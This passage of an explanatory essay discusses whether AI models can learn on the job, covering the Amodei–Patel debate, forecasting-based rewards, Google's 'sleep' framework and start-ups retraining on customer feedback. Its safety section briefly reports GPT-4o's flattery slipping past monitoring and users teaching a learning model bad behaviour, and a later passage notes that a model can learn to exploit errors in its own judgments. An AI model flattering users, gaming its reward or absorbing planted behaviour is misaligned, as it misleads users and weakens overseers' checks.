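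They also accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but they want the agent to decide when to update. Silver and Sutton hold a similar view about the value of long streams of experience, as does Ilya Sutskever. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he imagines superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error on the job. But he also said that nobody yet knows how to build such a system, and that current methods will go some distance and then "peter out".

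The main objection concerns safety. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer apply to a model that keeps learning, Transformer reported. Malicious users could also teach it bad behaviour, and new training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also become unsafe when the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and keeping an older policy as a fallback. But monitoring detects only what it measures. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery before a single planned release, and experts have much less time to try a model that changes every few hours.

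### Whether models need to learn on the job

Amodei argues that two existing methods "may just be enough". The first, training on a very wide range of tasks, gives a model more knowledge than any employee has. The second, learning from context, lets it pick up the particulars of a job. He compares a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. He says programmers who use Claude Code seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code.

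Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code preserves what earlier programmers learned. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, most of which nobody has written down. Amodei answered that a model could study the old interviews, the history of edits and viewers' reactions, and could ask the staff questions. They disagree about how much of a job someone can learn from records and questions alone.

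The wholesale simulation gives some support to each side. GPT-6 Astra made a profit without special training, while the much smaller model that Bansal and colleagues trained in the simulation still lost money in the final test, so better general ability mattered more than training in the simulation. But Astra and a related model usually failed to order the extra stock recommended in their own notes, which shows that having the right lesson in the context doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. The smaller model became much less likely to reverse its decisions after training changed its weights.

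Another argument for teaching skills before release is that it saves money, because a laboratory can train a model to use a browser once instead of having it learn again at every company. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel agrees about common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is particular to one company. He also takes the laboratories' spending on specific skills as a sign that they expect their models to learn poorly on the job. That doesn't quite follow, since teaching common skills in advance would save money even if models learned well.

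By January 2026, Lambert had also come to expect continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei is less committed to avoiding weight updates than his argument suggests, since he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Learning on the job may also improve without a single breakthrough. People seem to learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models need more examples than people do for each adjustment and are worse at judging their own work. If both weaknesses shrink gradually, learning on the job will improve gradually too, and laboratories can make up for some of the inefficiency with more computing power. Self-judgment may be the harder problem, because a model trained on its own judgments can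 learn to exploit errors in them.

### Late answers that can be replayed

Forecasting shows that a long delay doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose a model has to predict whether a law will pass within six months. A developer can take a question from two years ago, give the model only what people had written by then, and score its forecast at once. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the law passed and 0 if it didn't, a suitable reward is

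$$R=-(p-y)^2$$

This rewards honesty about uncertainty. If 70% of such laws pass, a 70% forecast loses 0.21 on average, while a 100% forecast loses 0.30.

The model can also try the same question eight times, because its forecast has no effect on the vote in parliament. The developer can score all eight forecasts, or any other forecast, equally well against the known result, so the bandit problem disappears. Cui and colleagues used old share prices in a similar way. Delay then rules out only the most recent questions, whose answers haven't arrived yet.

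The model may have read about the result in its early training, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is. A single result is also weak evidence of whether a forecast probability was right, since an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens.

Forecasting loses this advantage as soon as somebody acts on the forecast. If a bank refuses everyone the model expects to default, it never learns which of them would have repaid. Replaying old applications doesn't help, because the bank has no repayment records for people it turned away. Forecasting is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from delayed outcomes, but most deployed agents also have to learn the effects of their own actions.

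### What laboratories and start-ups are building

Google Research has published a method that could move what a model learns during use into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the "sleep" framework, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented on 27 October 2026. While awake, the model keeps new information in a short-term memory. During sleep, it takes no input and transfers that information to unused parts of the network, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them and trains on the ones that remain.

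In one test, the model learned to translate several new languages in turn and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. It also recalled information from contexts of up to ten million tokens. These results address forgetting, which is an obstacle to learning after deployment. But the tests involved remembering text and solving mathematics problems, and none required the model to work out which of its actions had led to a delayed result. Google has presented the framework as research, and Search Engine Journal discusses how it could affect Google's products if Google adopts it.

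Some start-ups already sell a more modest service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, has raised $45 million to retrain openly available models on feedback from each customer's own use. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Retraining models this way would test Patel's claim that weight updates need more data than one deployment provides. A law firm that reviews 50 contracts a month would need roughly a year to confirm that a new version had raised the share of acceptable reviews from 70% to 80%. Lawyers' corrections could make the learning itself much faster, since they show what a better review would have contained.
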